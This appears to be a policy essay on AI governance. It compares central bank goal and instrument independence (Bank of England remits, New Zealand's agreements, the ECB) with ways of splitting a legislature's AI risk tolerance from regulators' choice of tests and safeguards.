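# Separating politically set risk tolerance from expert-chosen instruments in AI governance

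## Choosing the goal and choosing the means

A legislature that regulates advanced artificial intelligence must settle who makes two decisions. The first is how much risk of catastrophe to accept in return for what the technology offers. The second is how to stay within that limit, which means choosing which AI models to test, what to test them for, and which precautions to require of the companies that build them. People can disagree about the acceptable risk even when they know all the facts. Choosing the tests and precautions seems more suited to specialists.

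For decades, politicians in many countries have chosen an economic aim, usually low inflation, and left an unelected central bank to set short-term interest rates to achieve it. Some designs for AI governance copy this arrangement. A legislature, or the states that sign a treaty, would set the acceptable level of risk, and an expert body would choose the tests and precautions. An expert body is an unelected organisation given decisions because of its technical knowledge, such as a central bank, a regulator or a treaty's technical committee.

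Lawmakers already face such choices. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) analyses a bill, which the California Senate had passed by 31 votes to 7, for a state commission on AI safety standards. At the federal level, the AI developer Anthropic drafted its own bill. It would let the government block a model only if the model threatened more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). Critics quoted in Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026) objected that this lets technology firms dictate acceptable body counts, which is partly an objection to who sets the threshold, whatever its level.

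### Two kinds of independence

In 1994 two economists, Debelle and Fischer, in *How Independent Should a Central Bank Be*, split the idea of central bank independence in two. *Goal independence* is the freedom to choose the final aims of policy. A bank that had it could decide, for instance, that steady output matters more than steady prices, and act accordingly. *Instrument independence* is the freedom to choose the means of reaching those aims, whoever set them. A bank can have either freedom without the other, at least on paper, so there are four combinations. (The Federal Reserve, or Fed, is the central bank of the United States.)

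| | The bank chooses its means | Others choose its means |
|---|---|---|
| **The bank chooses its goals** | Federal Reserve (disputed) | Federal Reserve from the Second World War to 1951 (a loose fit) |
| **Others choose its goals** | Reserve Bank of New Zealand, as of 1994 | A bank told only to hit a money-growth rate |

New Zealand is the clearest case of separating goals from means. A contract with the government stated the central bank's goals precisely, and the bank chose how to meet them. But the bank had some say in its goals. *Central Bank Autonomy, Accountability, and Governance* (Lybek, 2004) quotes the law of the time, under which the minister set the policy targets in agreement with the incoming governor.

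A central bank that must make the money supply grow at a set rate can choose neither its goal nor its means. The economist Milton Friedman proposed such a rule, with a constant rate of 4 percent (Fischer, 2015, *Central bank independence*).

People disagree about how much goal independence the Federal Reserve has. Debelle and Fischer credited it with "considerable goal independence" because its mandate was vague. The Manhattan Institute, a think tank, says it has little, since Congress determines the mandate. The Fed's own officials tend to take the second view. Bernanke (2010), speaking as the Fed's chairman in *Central Bank Independence, Transparency, and Accountability*, pointed out that Congress wrote maximum employment and stable prices into the law in 1977, and added that goal independence is hard to justify in a democracy. A speech from the Boston Fed said that elected representatives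 set the "what" of monetary policy and the Fed looks after the "how".

Everyone in this dispute agrees on the facts. Congress named the two aims but did not say what rate of inflation counts as stable prices, or how much employment is worth giving up to get there. The Fed's policy committee later set that rate at 2 percent itself. Fischer judges goal independence by who sets such "operational goals", and by that test the Fed has it. Money and Banking's *a primer on central bank independence* (2015) describes the same behaviour as a bank interpreting its mandate, and says it helps accountability.

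The word "goal" covers both a broad purpose and a number that stands for it. Lybek separates the two and gets three kinds of autonomy where Debelle and Fischer had two. A central bank with *goal autonomy* can choose its main objective from several listed in the law, and Lybek puts the Fed in this group. With *target autonomy*, the law fixes one main objective and the bank picks the number. His example is the European Central Bank, which must pursue price stability but chooses the figure that defines it. New Zealand's bank had only *instrument autonomy*, because its number was also set by an agreement with the government.

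The remaining case is a bank that can choose its goals but not its means. Debelle and Fischer give no example of this odd combination. The Fed of the 1940s may come closest. Bernanke recounts that during the Second World War it agreed to hold down interest rates on government debt to make the war cheaper to finance, and that it regained free control of rates only through a 1951 accord with the Treasury. Congress had not yet given the Fed a specific mandate, so it had room to choose its aims, but its commitment on rates left it little power to act on them. The example fits only loosely, because a 1946 law had set broad economic objectives for all federal agencies.

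### Why politicians delegate, and what they keep

Politicians hand the choice of means to central bankers partly because they do not trust themselves or their successors with it. Lower interest rates raise output and employment fairly soon, while the inflation from too much stimulus arrives later, so a government facing an election has a reason to overstimulate. As Bernanke describes it, the gains are popular at first but then disappear, leaving the inflation behind. Once households and firms expect the government to do this, they ask for higher wages and prices in advance, and the country ends up with more inflation and no extra output. A promise of low inflation is easier to believe from a central bank whose leaders do not stand for election. Inflation has tended to be lower in rich countries with more independent central banks, although economists dispute how much of the difference is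 due to independence. Another, simpler reason to delegate is that central bankers may know more.

Neither motive is a reason to hand over the goal as well. Debelle and Fischer's argument for keeping it political starts with a central bank facing a jump in inflation. The bank has to decide how fast to bring inflation down, and the faster it does so, the more output the country loses. This is a decision about who should bear which burden, and Germany's central bank, the Bundesbank, made it twice in the early 1990s. When inflation was rising in 1991, it could have raised short-term rates to, say, 15 percent and prevented some of what followed, but it chose a more gradual course. In the autumn of 1993, with the country in recession, it chose not to cut rates quickly, which slowed the recovery.

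Their model makes the point exact. Leaving out a constant factor, the central bank tries to keep the following sum as small as possible:

loss = π² + μ(x − x̄)²

Here π is inflation, x is output, x̄ is the level of output the country wants, and μ is the weight the bank gives to output relative to inflation. Economists can estimate how a change in interest rates will move π and x. They cannot derive μ in the same way, because μ expresses how much lost output is worth bearing for lower inflation, so choosing μ means choosing the goal. In the model, a bank that cares only about inflation (μ = 0) achieves zero inflation, but society can still be worse off because output falls further short of what people want.

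Debelle and Fischer concluded that the trade-off should not be left to the central bank, because they feared that a bank isolated from politics would concentrate too much on inflation. They acknowledged that their evidence for the trade-off was mixed. Regressions across countries showed no sign of it, so they relied on theory and on a comparison of Germany and the United States. Germany lost output worth about 3.6 percent of GDP for each percentage point by which it reduced inflation between 1981 and 1986, while the United States lost 1.8 percent between 1980 and 1984. Two countries are a small sample, but the case for a politically set goal requires only that well-run central banks face a trade-off, and few central bankers would deny that they do in the short run.

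The arrangement also requires politicians to be able to tell whether the bank is doing its job. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026), a paper on authority over very capable AI, observes that legislators with staff economists can compare inflation with the target and can replace the bank's leaders. It also cites the former central banker Paul Tucker, who holds that delegating to an independent agency is legitimate only if the agency has a clear and limited mandate, is transparent, and acts under explicit constraints.

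### The same division for AI

Lybek's three levels are more useful for AI than the original two. The top level is the risk a society tolerates, the middle is a measurable target that represents that risk, and the bottom is the instruments.

*Catastrophic AI risk* is the chance that an AI system causes or enables harm above a stated severity. California's SB 53 (2025), a transparency law for developers of the largest models, sets that severity at death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. *Risk tolerance* is how much risk a society, or those who decide for it, will accept in return for the benefits of an activity. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives the example of a company that, by releasing a model, accepts a 0.01 percent increase in the risk that a malicious actor acquires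 a biological weapon.

A *risk threshold* is a tolerance stated as a limit on the likelihood of harm of a given severity. As a hypothetical example, a legislature might rule that no model may add more than one in 10,000 to the yearly chance of an attack that kills more than 50 people. California's law specifies the severity but not the probability, referring instead to any "foreseeable and material" risk of such harm.

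The invented rule also limits only the model's *marginal risk*, which is the risk it adds to a chosen baseline, such as a world that already has the internet and earlier models. Criminals attacked computer networks long before they had AI, so a limit on the total risk of cyberattack would include a great deal of risk that a new model did not cause.

The middle level is the *operating target*, a quantity that an expert body can measure, influence and be judged by. In monetary policy this is the 2 percent inflation target, measured on a particular price index, and anyone can see whether the bank has met it. Nobody publishes a comparable figure for catastrophic AI risk, so an AI target would have to use a proxy. One candidate is the share of attempts to trick a model past its safeguards ("jailbreaks") that succeed, which would have to stay below 1 percent. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier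 Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) use that figure to illustrate what a company could commit to. None of the twelve companies whose safety policies they scored had made a commitment of this kind.

At the bottom are the instruments, and companies' policies already contain plenty of them:

- A *capability threshold* is a level of ability in a model at which extra safeguards or a halt are required. OpenAI placed one at the point where AI speeds up AI research so much that a new generation of models takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months running.
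- An *evaluation* is a test of what a model can do or tends to do. A tester might set the model "capture the flag" exercises, which are hacking puzzles, and compare it with a professional; Meta's policy describes dangerous cyber ability in these terms.
- A *safeguard* lowers the chance or severity of harm. Meta's policy, for its most dangerous category of model, restricts access to a small number of experts.

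Capability thresholds only partly fit the bottom level. An expert body would choose them to hold risk down, as a central bank chooses an interest rate, but they also serve as a proxy for risk, as a target does. Koessler and colleagues call capabilities an imperfect proxy. The harm a model does also depends on how many people want to misuse it, what other resources they have, and how well society has prepared.

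Developers have so far made most of the choices on all three levels. California's law requires large developers to publish how they define their thresholds and apply their mitigations, but lets them decide the content. Stelling and colleagues read twelve policies and found none that stated a tolerance as a combination of probability and severity. They argue that a company without a stated tolerance still sets one whenever it decides which safeguards are enough, and that outsiders then find the decision hard to examine. If Debelle and Fischer's terms are stretched to cover a private firm, such a developer has both goal independence and instrument independence. Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate actors to define risk thresholds.

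In monetary policy, the case for binding decision-makers in advance rests mainly on the temptation politicians face before an election. In AI, it rests at least as much on the temptation facing a company with a model ready to sell, which has a strong incentive to judge the risk acceptable once the estimates are in. Koessler and colleagues see this as a reason to set the limit in advance, but it is also a reason to doubt that the company should set it.

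Debelle and Fischer note in a footnote that even a central bank with no independence, whose whole task is to hit a given growth rate of money, still has to make technical decisions about how to hit it. They treated this as a minor ambiguity, and for money growth it probably is one, because a bank that uses a clumsy technique misses a number everybody can see. The ambiguity matters more for a limit on marginal risk, because somebody has to choose the baseline. It could be a world without AI models, a world with today's models, or one that includes the models competitors will probably release next year. Koessler and colleagues warn that with the last baseline, each company could behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to. The legislature's limit would read the same in all three cases, but the public would face different amounts of risk, so an expert body that picks the baseline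 also helps choose the goal.

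## Remit letters and policy targets agreements

A legislature that wants to set the goal itself has to state it in a document that leaves an expert body little room to choose a different one. Governments have been writing such documents for central banks since 1990. A public document in which elected politicians tell an expert body what to achieve is usually called a *remit*.

### The Chancellor's letter to the Bank of England

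For about 300 years, no law defined the Bank of England's purpose. *The Bank of England's statutory monetary policy objectives* (Salib and Ghazaleh, 2025) recounts that the Bank was founded in 1694 to raise money for a war against France, and that even the 1946 act that nationalised it did not define its purpose. In May 1997, days after an election, the new Chancellor of the Exchequer (finance minister), Gordon Brown, announced that the Bank would become independent.

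The Bank of England Act 1998 requires the Bank, in its monetary policy, to maintain price stability and, "subject to that", to support the government's economic policy, including its objectives for growth and employment. The act leaves the Treasury to define both price stability and the government's economic policy. The Treasury must do so in writing at least once every 12 months, publish the definitions and lay them before Parliament. The act also ended the Treasury's general power to give the Bank orders on monetary policy, so governments now ordinarily steer the Bank through the yearly remit letter.

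The Chancellor, John Healey, sent the latest letter on 28 October 2026. He confirmed a target of 2 percent, "as measured by the 12-month increase in the Consumer Prices Index", according to Financial News' *Healey confirms 2% inflation target for MPC* (2026). The Monetary Policy Committee, whose nine members set the Bank's interest rate, must treat the target as symmetric and applying at all times. Inflation had been 3.1 percent in August.

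The choice of index matters as much as the number. Until 2003 the target was 2.5 percent on a version of the older Retail Prices Index. The Chancellor then changed the index and the number together. The newer index usually shows lower inflation for the same prices, so the two targets were closer than they look. If the Bank had been free to choose the index, it could have loosened or tightened its own target without changing the number.

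Under a symmetric 2 percent target, inflation of 1 percent is as bad a miss as inflation of 3 percent. If the target were only a ceiling, a cautious committee could hold inflation near zero and still report success, even if some people lost their jobs as a result.

The remit applies the target "at all times" but accepts that shocks, such as a jump in energy prices, will push inflation off it. Reeves (2024), in *Remit for the Monetary Policy Committee*, written when she was Chancellor, let the committee tolerate a temporary deviation where forcing inflation back might cause "undesirable volatility in output", or where pursuing the target might feed dangerous imbalances in the financial system. Healey kept the allowance for shocks.

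Neither Parliament nor the Treasury has told the committee how long "temporary" is. Members of Parliament tried to write a deadline into the 1998 act and failed. The Treasury could set one in the remit, but since 2011, when inflation was high and the economy was still weak after the financial crisis, remits have referred only to the "medium term". Reeves asked the committee to publish the horizon it had chosen and the trade-off it had made between inflation and output.

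The Chancellor sets the inflation target, and the committee decides how quickly to return to it. Suppose inflation is 3.1 percent. One committee might raise interest rates sharply and be back at 2 percent within a year, while another might take three years and spare some jobs. Both could defend their choice under the same remit. The remit therefore leaves μ, the weight on lost output that Debelle and Fischer wanted politicians to choose, largely to the committee. The Chancellor can reply publicly that the committee is moving too fast or too slowly, but only after its unelected members have made the choice.

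The secondary objective is much vaguer. Reeves defined the government's economic policy as restoring "broad-based and resilient growth built on strong and secure foundations", and listed strategies that ran from industrial policy to a net zero economy. Answering a parliamentary question in March 2026, a Treasury minister repeated the phrase and said the government had no plans to change the remit (Livermore 2026, *Bank of England*). The phrase has no index or number attached, and it is hard to imagine how anyone could show that the committee had failed to meet the objective. Governments have found the secondary objective a convenient place to add aims, including energy security and action on climate change.

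The Chancellor's freedom is also limited. A House of Lords committee argued in 1999 that the letter must be a valid interpretation of the act, and that inflation in high single figures could not count as price stability. Salib and Ghazaleh think a 4 percent target, which some economists have proposed, would still be lawful. They also conclude that a Chancellor could not use the letter to give employment the same priority as price stability, because Parliament has already ranked price stability first.

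Within those limits, the Chancellor decides what the letter says. Parliament does not vote on it, and the law does not require the Chancellor to consult the Bank, although the two coordinate in practice. In 2023 a Lords committee asked the government to publish remits in draft. The government refused, partly because drafts might create long periods of uncertainty. Anyone copying the British model for AI would be copying a system in which "politically set" means set by the Treasury under a broad statute, while Parliament only observes.

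Chancellors have used this power sparingly. HM Treasury's *Monetary policy remit* (2021), from a Conservative government, confirms the target with the same sentence that Reeves and Healey later used for Labour. The Bank considers yearly letters unusual. Financial News' *Bank of England tells MPs annual remit setting is atypical* (2026) reports the Bank's evidence that in many other countries the central bank sets the target alone or jointly with the government, and reviews come perhaps every five years. The Bank gave this evidence to an inquiry that the Treasury Committee announced in September in *Is the framework for Bank of England independence still fit for purpose* (2026).

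A remit can also stray from goals into means. In 2013 the government amended the committee's remit and nudged it towards "forward guidance", the practice of announcing the likely future path of interest rates. Paul Tucker, then a deputy governor, later wrote that some of his colleagues worried about "subtle backseat driving". Reeves's version leaves forward guidance to the committee. Under it, the committee is still expected to work with the government on oversight when unconventional measures favour particular markets or activities, since those measures affect who gets credit.

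### New Zealand's signed agreements

Contracts called *Policy Targets Agreements* set the New Zealand central bank's targets. They were based on a 1989 law that gave the bank a single objective, price stability. David Caygill, the finance minister, and Don Brash, the bank's governor, signed the first agreement in March 1990.

| Agreement | Inflation target | What else was new |
|---|---|---|
| March 1990 | 0 to 2 percent by the end of 1992 | First agreement |
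| December 1990 | 0 to 2 percent by the end of 1993 | A new government allowed another year |
| December 1996 | 0 to 3 percent | A new coalition widened the range |
| December 1999 | 0 to 3 percent | The bank had to avoid unnecessary instability in output, interest rates and the exchange rate |
| September 2002 | 1 to 3 percent on average over the medium term | A new governor took office |
| September 2012 | 1 to 3 percent, with a focus on the 2 percent midpoint | A new governor took office |
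| March 2018 | 1 to 3 percent, with a focus on the 2 percent midpoint | The bank also had to support maximum sustainable employment |

Because the statute fixed the aim, the minister and the governor could bargain only over the range, the date and the events that would excuse a miss. The early agreements listed those events, among them changes in indirect taxes, large swings in import or export prices, and natural disasters. The British remit refers only to "shocks and disturbances". An outsider can more easily check an excuse against a list, but a list leaves out shocks that nobody foresaw.

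Between 1990 and 2002, the midpoint of the inflation target range doubled from 1 percent to 2 percent, although the statute's stated aim did not change. The bank also gained discretion over timing when the target changed from one with a fixed date to an average over the medium term, which let the bank decide how quickly to correct a miss. The 2018 agreement added employment a year before it became a statutory objective.

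A governor who had signed the agreement could not easily complain later that the target was impossible, and the minister learned before committing to a number whether the governor thought it achievable. But requiring the signature also gave the expert a share in choosing the goal. Although a minister could look for a more agreeable candidate before making an appointment, changing the target mid-term normally meant persuading the governor.

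In 2019 New Zealand replaced the policy targets agreement with a remit that the minister issues to a new monetary policy committee. The central bank now advises on the remit, and the minister decides. The same reform gave employment equal weight with price stability, but a new government reversed that part in 2023. Salib and Ghazaleh point out that New Zealand law still prescribes the procedure and content of the remit in more detail than British law does.

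### The bank that chose its own number

The Maastricht Treaty of 1992 gave the European Central Bank its aims but no inflation figure, so the bank sets its own. The treaty made price stability the primary objective and support for the European Union's general economic policies secondary. The British act ranks its objectives in much the same way, although Brown had intended them to be "exactly the same as the Fed".

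The European Central Bank decided in 1998 that price stability meant inflation below 2 percent. It changed this to below, but close to, 2 percent in 2003, and adopted a symmetric 2 percent target in 2021. A long spell of inflation at 1.2 percent would have met the 1998 definition but would miss the 2021 target. Europe's governments did not amend the treaty or vote on the new target.

Some scholars have suggested that the European Central Bank could use something like the British remit letter, at least to specify which economic policies it should support. The EU treaties are an obstacle because they forbid the bank to take instructions from governments or EU institutions. A law that shields an expert body this thoroughly also makes it harder for politicians to clarify a goal they left vague.

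Central bankers disagree about who should set the inflation target. The Bank of England's governor told the Lords committee in 1999 that his colleagues preferred the government to set it. In 2024 Sushil Wadhwani, a former member of the Monetary Policy Committee, recommended giving the choice to the Bank to show that the government was serious about stable prices, which he thought might also lower the interest it pays on its debt. His argument depends on lenders suspecting that politicians will one day relax the target. People could likewise suspect that a legislature would relax its limit on AI risk once a popular or militarily useful model exceeded it. But a government that raises its inflation target is likely to face higher borrowing costs soon afterward, while one that relaxed a limit on AI risk would face no comparable penalty.

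### A remit for an AI regulator

These documents share eight parts. The table gives an example of each for an imagined British AI safety regulator, using the one-in-10,000 limit from the previous section's hypothetical rule. The numbers in the AI column are placeholders.

| Part | Bank of England | Imagined AI safety regulator (illustration) |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Price stability | Keep catastrophic AI risk within a limit that Parliament accepts |
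| Metric | 12-month increase in the Consumer Prices Index | The yearly chance of an attack killing more than 50 people that a model adds, compared with a world that has only the models on sale on 1 January 2027 |
| Number | 2 percent, symmetric | At most one in 10,000 for each model |
| Time horizon | The medium term, with the committee choosing the speed | From a model's first use inside the company until its withdrawal, with 30 days to correct a breach |
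| Permitted exceptions | Temporary deviations after shocks, or to avoid financial imbalances | Use by approved teams in a declared emergency, such as an epidemic, with a minister's signature |
| Ranking of aims | Price stability, then growth and employment | The risk limit, then wide access to useful models |
| Review date | At least once every 12 months | Every 12 months, but only Parliament can move the baseline date |
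| Publication | The Treasury publishes the remit and lays it before Parliament | The same, with a committee of Parliament reading any secret annex |

A drafter could copy the arrangements for review and publication almost unchanged, and the aim is also easy to write. Ranking the aims takes one sentence, though agreeing on it may take a long political fight. The ranking would matter more than it does for the Bank. The inflation target is symmetric, so a committee that is too strict misses it, whereas a regulator that blocked every new model would meet a one-sided limit on risk. Any pressure to allow useful models would have to come from the second aim, which needs to be more specific than the Treasury's phrase about resilient growth.

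The metric is the hardest part, because catastrophic AI risk has no published figure like the inflation rate, and it is doubtful whether anyone can estimate the risk well enough to hold a regulator to a target. The Bank also has the advantage that a separate body, the Office for National Statistics, produces the inflation figure used to judge the Bank's performance.

If Parliament set a risk limit of "one in 10,000", it would also have to say whether the limit applies to each model or to all of them together, because 20 models that each add that much risk would together add about one in 500. With a single threshold of 50 deaths, the same limit would also apply to an attack that kills 60 people and one that kills 6 million. A serious remit would probably need several limits, with a lower permitted chance for each larger scale of harm.

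Time horizons do not carry over well from monetary policy either. A central bank that lets inflation run at 3 percent for a year can bring it back down, so New Zealand could sensibly ask for 1 to 3 percent "on average". An average limit on catastrophic risk would let a regulator follow several safe years with a very dangerous one, so the illustration applies the limit throughout a model's life. Even then, allowing 30 days to correct a breach is itself a risk tolerance, since the public bears the extra risk while the company makes repairs.

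Exceptions need the most care, because people will ask for them when the stakes are highest. A company might say that a foreign rival is about to release something more dangerous, or a health ministry might want a restricted model during an outbreak. If the regulator can grant such requests under a loose phrase like "exceptional circumstances", it decides how much risk to accept in the cases that matter most. The illustration therefore gives that decision to a minister, although ministers then face the temptations that led governments to delegate in the first place.

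A yearly review can also raise the accepted risk without anyone changing the limit in the remit. If the regulator reset the baseline each January and compared new models only with last year's, ten yearly increases of one in 10,000 would add up to about one in 1,000, while the limit in the remit stayed at one in 10,000. Britain faced a similar problem when it switched price indices in 2003, but the Chancellor made the change openly and adjusted the inflation target to match.

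The British proposals of 2024 and 2025 for governing frontier AI (the most capable models) contained little of this. The Labour Party's 2024 manifesto promised binding regulation for the handful of companies developing the most powerful models, but did not specify how much risk those rules should allow. Lord Holmes's Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill, reintroduced in the House of Lords in March 2025, came closer to creating an expert body with a written purpose. It proposed an AI Authority that would have regard to principles such as safety, transparency and fairness. The bill did not rank these principles or specify a severity of harm, a probability or a baseline.

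HM Treasury's separate remit for financial stability, *Remit and recommendations for the Financial Policy Committee (FPC)* (2026), calls a deeper understanding of AI risks "critical" to safe adoption in finance, but its passage on AI sets no limit on those risks. The Holmes bill came nearest to addressing the trade-off between safety and the gains from AI, in a principle that burdens on AI should be proportionate to their benefits. Under that wording, the authority would have weighed the two, and so would have decided much of the risk that the public accepts.

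## How well the division has held in central banking

Central banks in rich countries have worked under some version of this division for about thirty years. The limited evidence available suggests that it brought inflation down. Politicians have set the goals, but they have had much less control over who bears the costs of reaching them, especially since the financial crisis of 2007–09.

### The evidence on inflation

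Debelle and Fischer tested their proposal on 17 industrialised countries. They split an existing index of central bank independence into three parts and checked which parts correlated with lower inflation. The first part recorded whether the law named monetary stability among the bank's aims, which they treated as a rough sign that the bank lacked goal independence. The second covered appointments and the bank's legal relations with the government. The third measured the bank's control of its instruments, meaning its right to set its own lending rate and to refuse to finance the government.

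| Feature of the central bank | Regression with all three features | Regression without appointments |
|---|---|---|
| Law names monetary stability as an aim | −1.76 (1.72) | −2.28 (1.61) |
| Protected appointments and relations with government | −0.41 (0.45) | not included |
| Control of instruments, per point on the index | −1.02 (0.55) | −1.02 (0.55) |

Each figure is the difference in inflation, in percentage points, associated with the feature, with the standard error in brackets. Economists usually treat a coefficient as significant if it is at least about twice its standard error. The legal aim falls well short of that in both regressions. Control of instruments, at 1.85 times its standard error, passes only the lenient 10 percent test. The legal aim looks significant in a further regression (−4.27, with a standard error of 1.30), but apparently only because that regression leaves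 out control of instruments. Countries that gave their bank a clear aim also tended to give it control of its instruments, and 17 countries are too few to show which of the two mattered.

The regressions also did not test who chose the numerical inflation target, so a bank that picked its own number under a law requiring price stability would still count as lacking goal independence. The low inflation may have had another cause, since a public that hates inflation is likely both to elect governments that avoid it and to want an independent central bank.

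*Central Bank Independence Revisited* (Balls, Howat and Stansbury, 2018) returned to the question with later data. (Ed Balls had advised Gordon Brown when the Bank of England became independent.) The paper separated operational independence, which is close to Debelle and Fischer's instrument independence, from political independence, which is protection from government influence over the bank's goals and staff. In the 1980s, rich countries whose central banks had more operational independence had much lower inflation, after allowing for income, openness to trade and the exchange rate regime. Political independence made no difference. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to copy the division, because it suggests that politicians can keep some control over an expert body without losing the benefits of delegation. But the measure of political independence was based mostly on how central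 bankers were appointed and the length of their terms, so it tested control of the goal only indirectly.

The result is hard to confirm with data from later decades, because by the 2000s almost every rich country had given its central bank full operational independence, and all of them had low inflation. In a 2017 VoxEU column, Balls and his co-authors acknowledged that with so little variation the data could not show whether the old relationship still held.

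In a 2017 speech, *Central Bank Independence in Retrospect*, Debelle, then deputy governor of Australia's central bank, described their work more confidently, saying it showed that the 1994 findings held up with 20 more years of data. But he conceded that the case for independence in advanced economies "mostly relies on assertion, rather than empirical proof". Nobody knows what inflation would have been under less independent banks, and China's entry into the world economy was holding prices down at the same time.

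Debelle's best evidence is a single British episode. From mid-2010 to mid-2012 inflation stayed above the target, but people did not come to expect high inflation, and wage growth remained low. Debelle thinks that in earlier decades expectations would very probably have risen along with prices. The government did not raise the target, although doing so would have made the Bank of England's job easier.

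### How fast to bring inflation back

The same episode also shows how much the Bank decided. British workers took a large cut in real pay because wages grew more slowly than prices. The Monetary Policy Committee could have raised interest rates and ended the squeeze sooner, though jobs would have been lost, but it kept its rate at 0.5 percent throughout. That may well have been the right choice, but the Chancellor's remit would have permitted either one.

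Independent central banks may weigh inflation against lost output differently from the public. Debelle and Fischer found no sign that independence reduced growth over whole decades, but countries with more independent central banks tended to lose more output in recessions. Standard theory predicts the opposite, because people should be more likely to believe an independent bank's promises, so it should need a milder recession to bring inflation down. Posen separately found the same pattern and reports that reducing inflation seems to raise unemployment more where central banks are more independent.

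Debelle and Fischer suspected that investors believed Germany's Bundesbank but workers and employers did not, so the bank had to prove its toughness again in each recession. Another possibility is that independent banks care less about lost output, which would mean that delegation changed the goal. The evidence does not distinguish between these explanations, and the pattern itself depends on the measure used. The economist Robert Hall, who commented on their paper, called the paper "schizophrenic" on the subject because several of the countries with tough central banks had rather stable growth overall.

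Economists have proposed a way to take the choice back. Carl Walsh showed that a government could appoint a central banker who shares the public's μ, the weight on lost output in Debelle and Fischer's model, and add a penalty proportional to inflation, so that the banker minimises

π² + μ(x − x̄)² + tπ

where t is the size of the penalty. The penalty offsets the temptation to overstimulate the economy, and the shared μ makes the banker respond to a recession as the public would want. But the government has to know the banker's μ when it writes the contract. If it does not, Debelle and Fischer warn, the banker may aim for less inflation than society wants, because the penalty shrinks as inflation falls. A candidate for governor would probably struggle to put a number on it.

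### Who gains from asset purchases

After the financial crisis, central banks cut interest rates almost to zero. To stimulate the economy further, they created money to buy government bonds and other assets, a policy called quantitative easing. The purchases push up asset prices, which lowers the cost of borrowing and encourages spending. They also make people who already own shares or houses richer.

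Critics such as the philosopher Jens van 't Klooster object to this on democratic grounds. They argue that elected politicians should decide who gains and who loses, and that a mandate to keep prices stable does not authorise a central bank to do so. Balls and his co-authors, who support operational independence, raised a similar worry about the powers central banks had acquired since the crisis.

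Debelle answered that monetary policy had always affected the distribution of income. Changes in interest rates move money between savers and borrowers, and changes in the exchange rate help some industries and hurt others. Unemployment affects the distribution of income more than either, so a central bank that declined to act because it wanted to avoid favouring asset owners would not have been neutral. He also pointed out that unelected officials carry out politically chosen goals in many parts of government, and that central banks now explain themselves to parliaments far more than they used to.

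The first part of this answer is convincing, but the appeal to ordinary public administration is weaker. A central bank might reach 2 percent inflation by buying either government bonds or the bonds of large companies, and each choice would favour different people. Parliament can use the inflation rate to check whether the bank met its target, but not whether it chose the fairer route. Debelle himself granted that asset purchases might have larger distributional effects than older tools, and that this could compromise the legitimacy of instrument independence.

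He partly blamed governments, which with rare exceptions left the job of reviving demand to central banks. A bank with a legal goal then had to try anything that might help, however small the effect, or it would appear to be neglecting its duty. A fixed goal can therefore push an expert body towards more contentious instruments when the usual ones run out.

As one remedy, Balls and his co-authors suggested that when interest rates fall below a set level near zero, the Bank of England could send the government an open letter with its non-binding views on taxes and spending. In rare cases, the Bank might also credit a special government account with an amount fixed in advance, and ministers would decide how to spend it. This would return the choice of who benefits to politicians, although the Bank would still decide when to start.

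### Rescues at the edge of the mandate

In 2012 the European Central Bank announced that it was ready to buy the bonds of troubled euro-area governments, with no limit set in advance, if they accepted conditions. It presented the programme, called Outright Monetary Transactions, as monetary policy, arguing that fears of a euro break-up were preventing its interest rates from working in some countries. Opponents saw it as a way of financing governments, which the EU treaties forbid. The legal challenges, which VoxEU lists among the political attacks on central banks, reached the EU's Court of Justice. In 2015 the court ruled that the programme was a permissible instrument, but the announcement had calmed the bond markets long before then.

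British rules draw a clearer line on the use of public funds in rescues. If the Bank of England sees a material risk that a rescue will need public funds, it must notify the Treasury, and the Chancellor decides whether spending them is in the public interest. The Bank's own lending is harder to classify. After turmoil in the market for British government bonds in September 2022, the Bank built a facility to lend to pension schemes, insurers and some investment funds in a severe disruption. It opened the facility to applications in January 2025 (Bailey, 2025). The facility supports financial stability, but it also gives certain investors access to emergency cash that others lack.

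Balls and colleagues argue that governments should lead crisis management but place few restrictions on central bank lending. The obvious reason is that a central bank that waits for a parliamentary debate may act too late. A regulator facing a dangerous AI model could likewise argue for acting before consulting politicians, who would then learn only afterwards what risks it had accepted.

### How much bank capital is enough

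Financial stability is a closer match to catastrophic AI risk than inflation is, because it concerns rare disasters. Central banks can check their performance on inflation every month, when new figures come out, but ten years without a banking crisis might reflect good safeguards or luck. Debelle observed that governments have generally left the goal of financial stability vague, defining it mostly by its absence. Few people agree on what stability requires, although everyone agrees that it was missing in 2008.

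In Britain, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee watches for threats to the financial system as a whole. Like the Monetary Policy Committee, it receives a yearly remit, but HM Treasury's *Remit and recommendations for the Financial Policy Committee* (2025) has no equivalent of the 2 percent inflation target. It describes the purpose as avoiding serious interruptions to payments, lending and insurance. The Treasury sets no acceptable probability of a crisis and no required level of bank capital, and asks instead for rules that strike "the optimal balance to deliver resilience, growth and competitiveness".

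The Bank of England Act limits how cautious the Financial Policy Committee can be. The committee may not take steps that would, "in its opinion", be likely to do significant harm to the financial sector's capacity to support growth. It therefore judges for itself whether it has reached the main limit on its power.

Capital is the part of a bank's funding that absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. Regulators express it as a percentage of the bank's assets, with each asset weighted by its risk. More capital makes crises rarer and less costly, but it also raises banks' funding costs, which makes loans more expensive in ordinary years. In 2015 the committee judged that the major banks needed top-quality ("Tier 1") capital of around 14 percent. It lowered the figure to around 13 percent in December 2025.

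The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025) explains the decision. Some banks had become less important to the financial system, regulators had improved how they measure risk, and banks' assets had become less risky on average, at least by the official risk weights. The committee weighed the cost of more expensive credit against the benefit of fewer crises to find the capital levels likely to do most for long-run growth. The 13 percent figure lies towards the lower end of the resulting range.

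The analysis could not settle which point in the range to choose. A country that particularly feared banking crises could reasonably have picked a higher figure, giving up some cheap credit for extra safety, while one that wanted more lending might have chosen the same figure as the committee. Unelected experts therefore made a decision about risk tolerance. They explained it carefully and in public, which is more than many regulators do, but Parliament had given them no standard for making it.

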